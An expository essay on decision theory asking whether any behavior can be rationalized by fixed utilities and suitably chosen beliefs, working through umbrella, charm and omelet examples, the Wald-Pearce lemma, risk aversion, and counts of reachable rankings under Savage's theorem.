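# Whether Any Behavior Can Be Rationalized by Fixed Values and Suitably Chosen Beliefs

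## The question and what is needed to state it

In decision theory, what an agent chooses depends on how much it values the possible outcomes and how likely it thinks each one is. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. Explaining its choice requires both its values and its beliefs. In 1957, the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach used this point to argue against behaviorism, which tried to define states of mind by the outward behavior they dispose people to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of a person who wants to stay dry. This desire leads the person to carry an umbrella only if they think it might rain, and that belief leads them to carry one only if they want to stay dry.

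One piece of behavior fits many pairings of values with beliefs, some of them silly. In *How to read minds in behavior*, Bennett (1991) imagines an animal that lets out a piercing scream. One possible explanation is that it wanted to eat the eagle overhead and thought the scream would make the eagle fall dead. Bennett finds this absurd but wants a principled reason to reject it. The problem also arises in measurement. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study that uses language models' decisions as an illustration, found that the same choice data often could not separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities.

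Suppose an observer knows an agent's values exactly but not its beliefs. For any behavior, is there some set of beliefs, whether or not they are true or reasonable, that would make that behavior the best choice for an agent with those values?

### Utility, belief and expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the number measures how much the agent values that outcome. A belief, in the sense used here, is a probability distribution over whatever the agent is uncertain about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a convenient example, a person about to go for a long walk who must decide whether to bring an umbrella. The utilities are these:

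| | it rains | it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| carry the umbrella | 5 (dry, encumbered) | 5 (dry, encumbered) |
| leave it at home | 0 (wet) | 10 (dry, hands free) |

The columns are states, which are facts the walker is unsure of and cannot influence. Since there are only two, the probability *p* that it rains fully describes her belief.

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it might yield, weighted by their probabilities. Carrying the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it yields 0 if it rains, which has probability *p*, and 10 if it doesn't, so its expected utility is 10(1 − *p*). If the walker thinks rain has a 60% chance, leaving the umbrella is worth 4 and she should carry it. If she thinks the chance is 20%, leaving it is worth 8 and she should leave it. The two options tie when 10(1 − *p*) = 5, which gives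 *p* = 1/2. Her utilities are the same in both cases, so theoppposite choices come entirely from her different beliefs about rain.

It matters that the numbers stay put, and not only their order. The same encyclopedia entry runs the example again with utilities of 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with hands free. The three outcomes rank as before. But leaving the umbrella is now worth 2*p* + 8(1 − *p*), or 8 − 6*p*, and the threshold moves up to 2/3, so that a walker who puts rain at 60% leaves the umbrella behind. In general the threshold is

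$$p^{*}=\frac{u(\text{free, dry})-u(\text{encumbered, dry})}{u(\text{free, dry})-u(\text{wet})}$$

and by sliding the middle outcome up or down between the best and the worst one can put it anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer who knew only the ranking would therefore know very little about which beliefs go with which choice. A fixed utility function means fixed gaps between outcomes, and these gaps include the agent's attitude to risk. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to all of them, changes nothing, because the ratio in the formula stays the same.

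### Rationalizing, and the reachable set

To rationalize a behavior here means to specify a belief under which that behavior maximizes expected utility. Unlike in ordinary speech, the word doesn't imply that the belief is sensible or that the agent holds it.

Write *u* for the fixed utility function, *B* for the set of behaviors open to the agent, and *P* for the set of admissible beliefs, the ones that the observer is willing to consider. The reachable set contains every behavior that some admissible belief rationalizes:

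$$R(u,P)=\{\,b\in B:\ \text{for some } p\in P,\ \ \mathbb{E}_p[u(b)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_p[u(b')]\ \text{ for all } b'\in B\,\}$$

Here 𝔼ₚ[*u*(*b*)] is the expected utility of *b* under the belief *p*. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2024) starts with each action and collects all the beliefs that make it optimal under a given utility function. Carrying the umbrella is optimal for values of *p* from 1/2 to 1, and leaving it is optimal for values from 0 to 1/2. An action is reachable when at least one belief that makes it optimal is admissible. If every *p* is admissible, both actions are reachable.

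The inequality in the definition is weak, so a behavior is reachable even if it only ties with the alternatives. At *p* = 1/2, the walker's two options tie, so either is reachable. If an agent gives every outcome the same utility, all its options always tie, and any behavior is reachable under any belief. The question is therefore only interesting for agents that prefer some outcomes to others.

Economists have studied two related questions that are easy to confuse with this one. In the first, beliefs are known and utilities can vary. Ledyard (1984), in *The Scope of the Hypothesis of Bayesian Equilibrium*, showed for a class of games that almost any behavior can then be explained, because one can transform each player's utilities, without changing their order, so that any given undominated strategies form an equilibrium. In the second, both beliefs and utilities can vary. This question is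 trivial because, as Doval and colleagues remark, one can always choose a prior belief and a utility function that make the agent indifferent among all the actions it takes.

If utility is fixed and beliefs can vary, anywhere from almost no behaviors to all of them can be rationalized, depending on what counts as a behavior, what the beliefs are about, and which beliefs are admissible.

### What counts as behavior

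The simplest case is one choice from one menu. The walker takes the umbrella or leaves it, and the observer looks for a *p* that fits that choice.

An observer might instead see a sequence of choices. Zambrano (2004), in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory*, considers someone who carries an umbrella on some days and leaves it on others, in any order. Suppose this person believes the chance of rain is 3/4 before each day of carrying it and 1/4 before each day of leaving it. Zambrano shows that a single prior over whole weather histories can generate these forecasts, which need not be related to the actual weather. Zambrano also lets the utilities vary, and chooses 1 for suiting the weather and 0 for not. But the same beliefs also work with the walker's utilities in the table above. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 at either chance of rain, while leaving it is worth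 2.5 when the chance is 3/4 and 7.5 when it is 1/4. Any sequence of carrying and leaving can therefore be rationalized by changing only the beliefs.

For sequences, we must also define what counts as a match. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) counts a sequence as rationalized if some optimal strategy produces it with positive probability, so the agent only needs to have been able to receive news that would lead to it. The paper separately treats the case where the observer has data on a whole population and knows how often each sequence occurs. These frequencies are harder to match, since a sequence that one unlucky agent might follow need not be one that everybody could follow.

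A policy is also harder to rationalize because it specifies the agent's action in every situation, including situations that never come up. For example, a policy might be to carry an umbrella if the sky is dark and leave it if the sky is clear. A belief that rationalizes the policy has to make all of these actions right at once.

In its richest sense, behavior is a complete ranking of options. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty, took an act to be any function that assigns an outcome to every state, and took the agent to have preferences over all such functions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out, some of these acts are impossible to perform, such as one that yields a miserable wet stroll whether it rains or is sunny. A belief rationalizes the ranking if ordering the acts by their expected utility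 under that belief reproduces it. This leaves very little freedom in choosing the belief. Suppose the walker is indifferent between leaving the umbrella and a sure outcome worth 4. Then 10(1 − *p*) = 4, so *p* = 0.6, and every other comparison in her ranking must also hold at *p* = 0.6, or no belief rationalizes the ranking.

### What the beliefs are about

In Savage's setting, the agent is uncertain only about the state. The state and the act together determine the outcome, and the agent knows which outcome each combination produces. The walker doesn't know whether it will rain, but knows what will happen with or without an umbrella in either case.

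A third option for her is to leave the umbrella at home and recite a charm against rain. Reciting the charm is a small nuisance that lowers her utility by 1, so this option is worth −1 if it rains and 9 if it doesn't. No belief about the weather can make it best, because leaving the umbrella without reciting the charm is better by 1 in both states. The option is strictly dominated, which means that some other option, or some lottery over other options, is better in every state.

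But suppose she believes in charms, and thinks rain has a 60% chance if she keeps quiet and a 10% chance if she recites. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5, and leaving it without reciting is worth 4. Leaving it and reciting is worth 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 9, which is 8, so she should recite. Her utilities are the same as before. The dominated option entered the reachable set because her belief is act-dependent, meaning that the probabilities vary with the action. Bennett's screaming animal has the same kind of belief.

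The formal difference is small. The expected utility of an act weights each outcome by its probability on the supposition that the agent performs that act. Savage derives all these probabilities from one distribution over states. Without that requirement, each act can have its own distribution over outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's later theory uses probabilities conditional on the act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why someone might want them, using the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. Smoking changes how long the smoker is likely to live, so the possible lengths of life ahead can't serve as Savage's states, though they would be a natural choice. To apply his theory, one has to redescribe the states, for instance as the smoker's physiological propensity to react to smoking.

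The same method works for the charm. If the states specify whether charms work as well as whether rain is coming, reciting the charm is no longer dominated, because in one state it prevents rain that would otherwise fall. So the distinction between beliefs about states and beliefs about the effects of actions depends partly on how we define the states. The reachable set depends on whether we fix in advance what each action does in each state, leaving the agent no room to believe otherwise.

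Work on artificial agents makes much the same distinction. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) splits an agent's model of the world into how hidden states produce observations and a rule for how actions change the state. Levine adds that an agent unsure of this rule can treat it as one more hidden fact. An agent that is mistaken about the rule can look incompetent or seem to have odd goals. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) describes a method for inferring people's intentions that treats seemingly poor actions as near-optimal given mistaken beliefs about how actions affect the environment. In simulation and in a study with 12 participants, the method modeled people's intentions more accurately.

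### Which beliefs are admissible

At a minimum the probabilities must be coherent, meaning that none is negative and they add up to 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent starting belief. Objective Bayesians require more, typically that an agent with no reason to favor one possibility over another spread its belief evenly. For a walker who knows nothing about the weather, an even spread means *p* = 1/2. That is exactly the threshold under the first set of umbrella utilities, so both choices remain in the reachable set. Under the second set, with its threshold of 2/3, only leaving the umbrella does. An observer might also tie beliefs to evidence. If the walker has heard a forecast she trusts, and no reasonable reading of it puts the chance of rain above 40%, then carrying the umbrella is no longer in the reachable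 set under the first utilities. Bennett's protection against the eagle story partly takes this approach, tying an animal's beliefs to facts about its surroundings and to what it can sense of them.

Other limits concern how beliefs change. Bayes' rule determines how an agent gets from its prior, its belief before seeing a piece of evidence, to its posterior, its belief afterwards. Suppose the walker starts with a 30% chance of rain, and thinks that the sky is dark on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones. She then gives probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 to a dark sky followed by rain, and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 to a dark sky with no rain. When she sees that the sky is dark, she drops the possibilities with a clear sky and scales up the remaining two so that they add up to 1, which puts rain at 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%. She would have left the umbrella at home before she saw the sky, but now she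 should take it.

The rule allows any prior. If her prior for rain is zero, her probability of rain stays at zero however black the clouds, and she can leave the umbrella at home for the rest of her life without breaking the rule. The rule also leaves open what she takes a dark sky to mean. Suppose she carries the umbrella under clear skies and leaves it at home under dark ones. If she must agree that dark skies go with rain in the proportions above, no prior rationalizes this policy. To carry the umbrella under a clear sky, she would need a prior of at least 80%, and a dark sky would then raise her probability of rain to at least 94%, so she should carry it under a dark sky too. But if the observer also lets her believe that the sky is dark on 20% of rainy mornings and 80% of dry ones, a prior of 50% rationalizes the policy. Her probability of rain is then 80% under a clear sky and 20% under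 a dark one, so the policy maximizes her expected utility.

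## One choice from a menu when consequences are known

Suppose an agent chooses once from a finite menu, knows what every option yields in every state, and can believe anything about which state holds. As the example of the walker's charm showed, no belief can rationalize choosing an option that a single rival beats in every state. But an option can also be impossible to rationalize when no single rival beats it in every state, which is easy to miss if one compares options two at a time.

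Take three options and two states, with these utilities:

| | state 1 | state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| C | *x* | *x* |

A and B could be bets on opposite sides of a match, and C could be keeping the money. If *p* is the probability of state 1, A is worth 3*p*, B is worth 3(1 − *p*), and C is worth *x* whatever *p* is. C is best when *x* is at least as large as both other values. The larger of those two is smallest at *p* = 1/2, where both are 1.5, so C can be best only if *x* is at least 1.5. At *x* = 2, for example, C is best when 3*p* ≤ 2 and 3(1 − *p*) ≤ 2, that is, when *p* is between 1/3 and 2/3.

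At *x* = 1, no belief makes C the best choice, even though A does worse than C in state 2 and B does worse than C in state 1. If the agent tossed a fair coin to choose between A and B, its expected utility would be 1.5 in either state, which is more than C yields. This rules out C even if the agent can't toss a coin, because under any belief the toss is worth the average of what A and B are worth. At least one of them must therefore be worth 1.5 or more, though which one depends on the belief.

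### The Wald-Pearce lemma

Suppose the menu and the set of states are finite, and any probability distribution over the states is allowed as a belief. Then an option is best under some belief exactly when no other option or lottery over options beats it in every state. Abraham Wald proved a related result in statistics in the 1940s, and the game theorist David Pearce proved this one in 1984. Battigalli (2025), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, describes Pearce as the last person to discover it.

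One direction is easy to prove. If a lottery does better than option *c* in every state, it has a higher expected utility than *c* under every belief. The lottery's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the options in it, so under each belief at least one of those options does better than *c*, and *c* is never best.

The other direction requires finding a belief, and Battigalli gets it from John von Neumann's minimax theorem. For a lottery *q* that picks option *a* with probability *q*(*a*), define its advantage over *c* in state *s* as

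$$D(q,s)=\sum_{a}q(a)\,u(a,s)-u(c,s)$$

and let *D*(*q*, *p*) be the average of these advantages when the states have the probabilities in *p*. The option *c* is best under *p* if no lottery has a positive advantage, so *c* is reachable exactly when

$$\min_{p}\max_{q}D(q,p)\le 0$$

Similarly, no lottery beats *c* in every state exactly when

$$\max_{q}\min_{s}D(q,s)\le 0$$

In this second expression, we can replace the minimum over states with a minimum over beliefs, because an average is never lower than the smallest number in it, and a belief that is certain of the worst state attains that number. The two expressions now differ only in whether the minimum or the maximum comes first. The order makes no difference here, by von Neumann's theorem, because the quantity is an average in both *q* and *p*. The two expressions are therefore equal, so if one is at most zero, the other is too.

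When *x* = 1, both numbers are 0.5. The coin toss beats C by 0.5 in every state, and at *p* = 1/2 no lottery has a larger advantage over C. As *x* rises, both numbers fall as 1.5 − *x*, reaching zero at *x* = 1.5, where C becomes reachable.

The belief can be found from a graph that plots each option as a point, with its utility in state 1 on the horizontal axis and its utility in state 2 on the vertical axis. The lotteries fill in the polygon between the points. Anything that beats *c* in both states lies above it and to its right. If the polygon doesn't enter that region, a straight line through *c* can separate the polygon from the region. The line can't slope upward, because it would then cut into the region, so its equation is *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ = constant, with neither coefficient negative. Scaled to add up to 1, the coefficients are the belief. When *x* = 1.5, C lies on the segment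 between A and B, and the only separating line has equal coefficients, so *p* = 1/2. When *x* = 2, C is a corner of the polygon and many lines separate it from the region, so *p* can range from 1/3 to 2/3.

Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory*, express this picture algebraically using Farkas' lemma, a result about when a set of linear inequalities has a solution. For each option, there is either a belief that rationalizes it or a lottery that beats it in every state, but never both. Linear programming can find whichever one exists.

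The argument also works if the observer rules out some beliefs, provided that the admissible set is closed and contains every average of its members. An option is then reachable exactly when no lottery beats it under every admissible belief. This follows from a more general duality lemma in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016). Suppose *x* = 2 and the observer is sure that the agent's *p* is between 0.7 and 0.9. A is then worth at least 2.1, so C is not reachable, even though no lottery beats it in both states.

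In game theory, the states are the other players' moves, and what the agent knows about those players can limit its beliefs. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, asks which beliefs rationality alone excludes. If an agent knows that its opponent maximizes expected utility and knows the opponent's utilities, it must assign zero probability to any move that no belief would make best for the opponent. In Bernheim's example, one player's fourth strategy is best only if the opponent might play a particular move. No belief makes that move best for the opponent, so none of the player's permitted beliefs can justify the fourth strategy.

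### Why the fixed values must include risk attitude

Suppose the numbers in the table are dollars and *x* = 1. If the agent's utility equals the amount of money, no value of *p* makes C the best choice. If its utility is instead the square root of the amount, A is worth about 1.73*p* and B about 1.73(1 − *p*), while C is still worth 1. C is then best for any *p* between about 0.42 and 0.58.

Both agents prefer $3 to $1 and $1 to nothing. They differ only in how they feel about risk, and that difference puts C in one agent's reachable set but not the other's.

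In a 2016 note, Battigalli and colleagues use the same menu, scaled down so that the bets pay 1 and the safe option pays 1/3. The utility of an amount *c* is *c*^(1/θ), where a larger θ means greater risk aversion. The safe option becomes reachable when θ is log₂3, or about 1.58. The square root is the case θ = 2, which is above this threshold. At θ = 5, the safe option is best for any *p* between about 0.20 and 0.80.

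As this happens, fewer beliefs rationalize A, but at least one always does. An agent that is certain of state 1 sees no risk in A, so it takes A however much it dislikes risk.

Weinstein (2016), in *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior*, and Battigalli and colleagues independently proved the general result that making an agent more averse to risk can add options to its reachable set but can't remove any. An agent is made more averse to risk by transforming its utilities with an increasing function φ that is concave, meaning its graph never bends upward.

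The proof uses the Wald-Pearce lemma twice. Suppose *c* is reachable under the old utilities. By the lemma, no lottery beats it in every state, so for each lottery there is some state in which *c* yields at least as much utility as the lottery does on average. Applying φ to both numbers keeps them in the same order. Because φ is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the lottery's transformed utilities is no higher than its transformed average, so *c* still yields at least as much as the lottery in that state. No lottery therefore beats *c* in every state under the new utilities, and by the lemma some belief, possibly different from the old one, makes *c* best.

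Convex functions, which bend the other way, make the agent more fond of risk and can only shrink the set. In *The comparative statics of dominance*, Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) identify exactly which transformations enlarge the set in every finite menu. Apart from degenerate cases that make utility constant in all but at most one state, these transformations apply an increasing concave function within each state. The function can differ between states, but the transformed utilities in one state can't depend on the utilities in another. Cubing the utilities, which is concave below zero and convex above it, adds options to the set in some menus and removes them in others.

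Curello and colleagues show that a fallback the observer doesn't know about can't explain an agent's choice of a strictly dominated option, because having a fallback has the same effect as being less averse to risk. Suppose the agent in the example has linear utility and can exchange whatever it ends up with for 0.5. The bets now yield 3 or 0.5, so the coin toss is worth 1.75 instead of 1.5. C still yields 1, which is now 0.75 less than the coin toss is worth instead of 0.5 less.

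### When only the order of outcomes is known

Some results seem to give beliefs much more power because they let the utilities vary too. In *Pure Strategy Dominance*, Borgers (1993) considers an observer who knows only how the agent ranks the outcomes and can choose any belief and any utility function that respects the ranking. The observer can then rationalize an option unless, for every nonempty set of states, some single rival is at least as good in every state in the set and better in at least one.

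C passes this test for any positive *x*, since A is worse than C in state 2 and B is worse than C in state 1. An agent who is averse enough to risk could choose even a certain cent over the two $3 bets. With the power utilities above, this requires θ to be at least about 8.2.

An option can still fail even if no single rival beats it in every state. Suppose C pays $1 in both states and its rivals pay (2, 1) and (1, 2). If state 1 has any probability, the option paying (2, 1) is better than C, and if it has none, the option paying (1, 2) is. No increasing transformation of the utilities can change this. Chen and Luo (2009), in *Rationalizability in general settings*, point out that Borgers's condition for failing lies between two kinds of strict dominance. An option that a single rival beats in every state always fails, and any option that fails loses in every state to some lottery. Guarino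 (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, extends the test to choices made in sequence.

Ledyard's theorem about equilibria also depends on changing the utilities, and takes as given a prior that assigns positive probability to every possibility. In our example, if we fix the belief at *p* = 0.9 and C pays $1, changing the utility alone can change which option is best. Under square-root utility, A is still worth about 1.56 and C is worth 1. If we take eleventh roots instead, A is worth about 0.995 and C is still worth 1, so C is best.

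If utility is fixed and linear, no belief makes C best, so the theorem doesn't show that beliefs alone can rationalize every undominated choice. Ledyard concluded that the hypothesis of equilibrium constrains behavior only when combined with assumptions about utilities and priors.

### How many options survive

Suppose there are *n* options and two states, and every payoff is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. We can get a rough idea of how much the lemma rules out by counting the options that no single rival beats in both states.

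Sort the options by their payoff in state 1, from highest to lowest. Only the options above a given one beat it in state 1, so only they could beat it in both states. The option in place *k* therefore survives exactly when its payoff in state 2 is higher than that of all *k* − 1 options above it. Statisticians call such a value a record. The payoffs in state 2 have nothing to do with the order, so any of the first *k* options is equally likely to have the highest one, and the chance that it is the *k*th is 1/*k*. Adding up these chances gives the expected number of survivors:

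$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$$

This is about 2.9 for 10 options, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The shape of the distribution makes no difference.

Lotteries also eliminate any surviving option that lies below a line between two others in the picture. If payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, about 4 options out of 100 remain, and these form the reachable set. Fixed values therefore exclude the other 96 or so, whatever the agent believes about the state.

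The figure depends heavily on the menu. With a third state, the same argument applies, except that the option in place *k* must survive among the first *k* in the two remaining states. The expected number that no single rival beats rises to about 14 out of 100. Real menus also tend not to be random. If doing well in one state means doing badly in the other, as with insurance or betting, many more options survive, and one can easily construct a menu on which all do. If some options are better made than others, fewer survive.

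### Beliefs that leave every state possible

A belief that assigns zero probability to some state can rationalize odd choices. If the menu also includes an option D that yields 3 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, then D matches A in state 1 and is worse in state 2. An agent certain of state 1 is indifferent between D and A, so this belief can rationalize choosing D.

An observer might rule out such certainty and require every state to have positive probability. The relevant condition is then that an option isn't weakly dominated, meaning that no other option or lottery is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The textbook by Battigalli and colleagues shows that, for finite menus, an option is best under some such belief exactly when it meets this condition. A weakly dominates D, so no such belief makes D best.

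Requiring an agent to give every possibility some probability can greatly reduce the choices that beliefs can rationalize. Suppose a painting worth $100 to the agent is sold in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If any belief is allowed, the agent can rationally bid $1, because it might be sure that somebody else will bid $500, and then all bids below $500 lose and tie for best. If the agent must give some probability to every possible highest bid by the others, only a bid of exactly $100 can be rationalized, because a lower bid would sometimes lose a painting the agent could have bought for less than $100, and a higher bid would sometimes win it for more than $100.

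With infinitely many options, the equivalence can fail. The textbook's example has an option for every number *a* from 0 to 1, which yields *a* in state 2 and √(1 − *a*²) in state 1. The option *a* = 0 yields 1 in state 1, more than any other option does, so nothing weakly dominates it. But moving from 0 to 0.01 gains 0.01 in state 2 and loses only about 0.00005 in state 1. If the agent gives state 2 any positive probability, a small enough move away from 0 raises the expected payoff. So *a* = 0 is best only for an agent that rules state 2 out completely.

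### How little one choice can test

Any option that no lottery beats in every state is best under some belief, so an observer often learns nothing from a single choice about whether the agent maximizes expected utility. Lo (2000), in *Rationalizability and the savage axioms*, proves that an observer who sees one choice from a finite set of acts on a finite set of states can't distinguish expected utility from any other theory of preference that satisfies Savage's axiom P3. The axiom requires, roughly, that an act gets better if we replace its outcome in some states with one the agent prefers.

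Lo's argument relies on Borgers's kind of dominance, so it assumes that the observer doesn't know the agent's exact utilities. If they are known, one choice can be more informative. Chen and Luo give an example with the same structure as A, B and C. Suppose the utilities are those in the table, with *x* = 1, and the agent has no single value for *p* but considers every value from 0.3 to 0.7 possible. It judges each option by its lowest expected utility in that range. A and B each score 0.9 and C scores 1, so the agent chooses C. An observer who knows the utilities can conclude that the agent isn't maximizing expected utility under any belief. An observer who knows only the order of the outcomes could explain the same choice by replacing the utilities with their square roots and setting *p* = 1/2.

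Even knowing the utilities doesn't help if the agent can also choose the coin toss. The toss yields an expected 1.5 in either state, so the cautious agent, too, prefers it to C, and neither theory allows the agent to choose C.

An observer learns more from a second menu if the agent's belief stays the same. According to Zambrano, Larry Epstein showed in 2000 that observers who don't know the agent's utilities need choices from at least two menus, made with the same belief, to refute expected utility. A second menu also helps when the utilities are known. Suppose the agent takes C from the original menu at *x* = 2, and then takes A when the only alternative is a certain 2.5. Some belief rationalizes each choice separately, but the first requires *p* to be at most 2/3 and the second requires it to be at least 5/6, so no single belief rationalizes both.

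## Whole rankings of options and Savage's theorem

Each new menu can narrow the range of beliefs that fit an agent's choices. A complete ranking of acts narrows that range as far as choices between acts can. If the utility function is fixed, hardly any rankings can be produced by varying the agent's beliefs.

### Savage's setting and axioms

Savage's own example of a choice between acts, which Gaifman and Liu discuss in *Context-Dependent Utilities* (2015), is a man finishing an omelet. His wife has already broken five good eggs into a bowl, and there is a sixth egg that may be good or rotten. Savage gave no utilities, but suppose they are the numbers in this table:

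| | the egg is good | the egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| break it into the bowl | 10 (six-egg omelet) | 0 (no omelet, five eggs ruined) |
| break it into a saucer | 9 (six-egg omelet, saucer to wash) | 5 (five-egg omelet, saucer to wash) |
| throw it away | 5 (five-egg omelet, good egg wasted) | 6 (five-egg omelet) |

If *g* is the probability that the egg is good, the bowl is worth 10*g*, the saucer 5 + 4*g*, and throwing the egg away 6 − *g*. Three acts have six possible strict rankings, and the man's ranking takes four of them as *g* rises from 0 to 1. The other two put the saucer last. No value of *g* does this, because the saucer is worse than throwing the egg away only if *g* is below 1/5, and worse than the bowl only if *g* is above 5/6.

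Four out of six is a large share, but Savage's agent ranks far more than the three things the man can actually do. It ranks every way of assigning outcomes to states, and its ranking must satisfy several axioms.

The first axiom, P1, requires the ranking to be complete and transitive. P2 is the sure-thing principle: if two acts yield the same outcome in some states, what they yield there doesn't affect which act is better. For example, if snow would cancel the walker's outing whatever she packs, how she would spend a snowy day has no bearing on whether she should pack the umbrella. P3 requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order in every event it considers possible. P4 requires that the agent's preference between betting on two events not depend on the prize. If the walker would rather bet on rain than on sunshine to win a coat, she would also rather bet on rain to win a car, since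 her preference is supposed to come from how likely she thinks each is.

P5 only excludes an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. P6 requires that, for any strict preference between two acts, the states can be divided so finely that changing what either act yields in any one piece, even to something terrible, doesn't reverse the preference. A long series of coin tosses would divide the states this way, because each particular sequence of heads and tails is very unlikely. A seventh axiom deals with acts that have infinitely many outcomes.

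Savage proved that if a ranking satisfies the axioms, there are a probability distribution *p* and a utility function *u* such that, for any acts *f* and *g*,

$$f\succsim g\iff \sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))\ \ge\ \sum_s p(s)\,u(g(s))$$

where *f* ≿ *g* means that the agent likes *f* at least as much as *g*. As Baccelli explains in *Expected Utility in 3D* (2021), Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many states, but close variants work with finitely many if the set of outcomes is rich enough. The theorem also has a uniqueness clause. Only one *p* fits the ranking, and *u* can change only in its scale and zero point, so that *au* + *b* with positive *a* does as well as *u*. The clause takes for granted that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which, as Karni stresses in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), is a convention that choices cannot test.

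### One ranking for each belief

Decision theorists usually use the theorem to derive a belief from a ranking. For an observer who already knows *u*, it is more useful to start with the belief and derive the ranking. Every belief, combined with *u*, produces a ranking, and two different beliefs can't produce the same one, because the theorem's uniqueness clause allows only one probability distribution to fit each ranking. The reachable set therefore contains exactly one ranking for each belief.

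To see why different beliefs lead to different rankings, suppose two walkers have the same utilities, but the first thinks the chance of rain is 30% and the second thinks it is 50%. A bet that yields an outcome worth 1 if it rains and an outcome worth 0 otherwise is worth 0.3 to the first walker and 0.5 to the second. The first therefore prefers a certain outcome worth 0.4 to the bet, while the second prefers the bet.

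If the walkers' beliefs about rain are closer together, say 52% and 58%, there may be no outcome with a utility in between. Some of their choices between bets will still differ if the states are divided finely enough. Suppose both think a certain coin is fair. Four tosses have 16 equally likely sequences, so a bet on nine of them wins with probability 9/16, or about 56%. If both bets offer the same prize, the first walker would rather bet on those nine sequences than on rain, and the second would rather bet on rain.

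### Eight rankings out of 362,880

With only a few states and outcomes, many beliefs produce the same ranking, and one can count the rankings that some belief produces. Suppose the walker's outcomes are worth 0 (wet), 0.4 (dry but carrying an umbrella) and 1 (dry with her hands free). Each act can be written as a pair of utilities, the first if it rains and the second if it stays dry. Carrying the umbrella is (0.4, 0.4) and leaving it at home is (0, 1). There are nine such acts, which can be strictly ordered in 9!, or 362,880, ways.

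Nine acts make 36 pairs. In 27 of them, one act is at least as good as the other in both states and better in at least one, so it ranks higher under every belief that gives both states some probability. These 27 include the pairs of constant acts, which yield the same outcome in both states. The expected utility of a constant act is the utility of its outcome, so (1, 1) ranks above (0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4) ranks above (0, 0) under every belief.

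In the other nine comparisons, one act is better if it rains and the other is better if it doesn't. The act (*a*, *b*) ties with (*c*, *d*) when *p*(*a* − *c*) = (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*), so the odds of rain at which they tie are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{d-b}{a-c}$$

The gap between two of the utilities can only be 0.4, 0.6 or 1. Dividing one gap by another gives just seven different odds:

| odds of rain | probability of rain | what changes as rain becomes likelier |
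|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2/7 | (1, 0) overtakes (0, 0.4) |
| 0.6 | 3/8 | (1, 0.4) overtakes (0, 1) |
| 2/3 | 2/5 | (1, 0) overtakes (0.4, 0.4) |
| 1 | 1/2 | (1, 0) overtakes (0, 1), (1, 0.4) overtakes (0.4, 1), and (0.4, 0) overtakes (0, 0.4) |
| 3/2 | 3/5 | (0.4, 0.4) overtakes (0, 1) |
| 5/3 | 5/8 | (1, 0) overtakes (0.4, 1) |
| 5/2 | 5/7 | (0.4, 0) overtakes (0, 1) |

The ranking of the acts stays the same between any two neighboring odds in the table. The seven odds leave eight intervals, so varying the walker's beliefs can produce only eight strict rankings. When rain is very unlikely, she ranks the acts by what they yield in dry weather and uses the rainy outcome only to break ties. When rain is very likely, she does the reverse. There are also nine rankings with ties, one at each of the seven odds and one each for certainty of rain and certainty of dry weather.

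Of the 362,880 rankings, only 42 respect dominance, and not all of those are reachable. If the observer could also choose any utility between 0 and 1 for the middle outcome, then 16 of the 42 would be reachable. With that utility fixed at 0.4, eight are reachable.

A cautious walker might have one of the unreachable rankings, such as one that puts carrying the umbrella, (0.4, 0.4), above both (0, 1) and (1, 0). She respects dominance, and wanting to avoid the risk of getting wet doesn't seem strange. But ranking the umbrella above (0, 1) requires a chance of rain of at least 60%, and ranking it above (1, 0) requires a chance of at most 40%. Her caution can't justify the ranking either, because the utilities already include her attitude to risk.

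A larger set of outcomes makes the reachable share even smaller. With two states and four outcomes, there are 16 acts and about 21 trillion strict rankings of them. The four utilities have six gaps between them, so acts tie at no more than 31 different odds, and at most 32 strict rankings are reachable.

These counts depend on the agent ranking every act, including impossible ones. Gaifman and Liu point out that one act in the omelet example would produce a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. They prove that for problems with finitely many acts, outcomes and events, the theory needs only two constant acts rather than one for every outcome, which removes many of the impossible acts. Still, an observer who only watches the man cook learns at most which of three acts he picks, and four of the six possible rankings of those acts were reachable. To learn the rest of his ranking,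 the observer would have to offer him bets or ask him about hypothetical choices.

### What two menus can exclude

Even without a whole ranking, two choices can be enough to show that no belief rationalizes an agent's behavior, because they can require incompatible beliefs. Suppose the agent takes the sure option C = (2, 2) from a menu that also contains the bets (3, 0) and (0, 3), and then takes (0, 0.1) over (1, 0). The first choice requires *p*, the probability of state 1, to be at least 1/3, and the second requires it to be at most 1/11.

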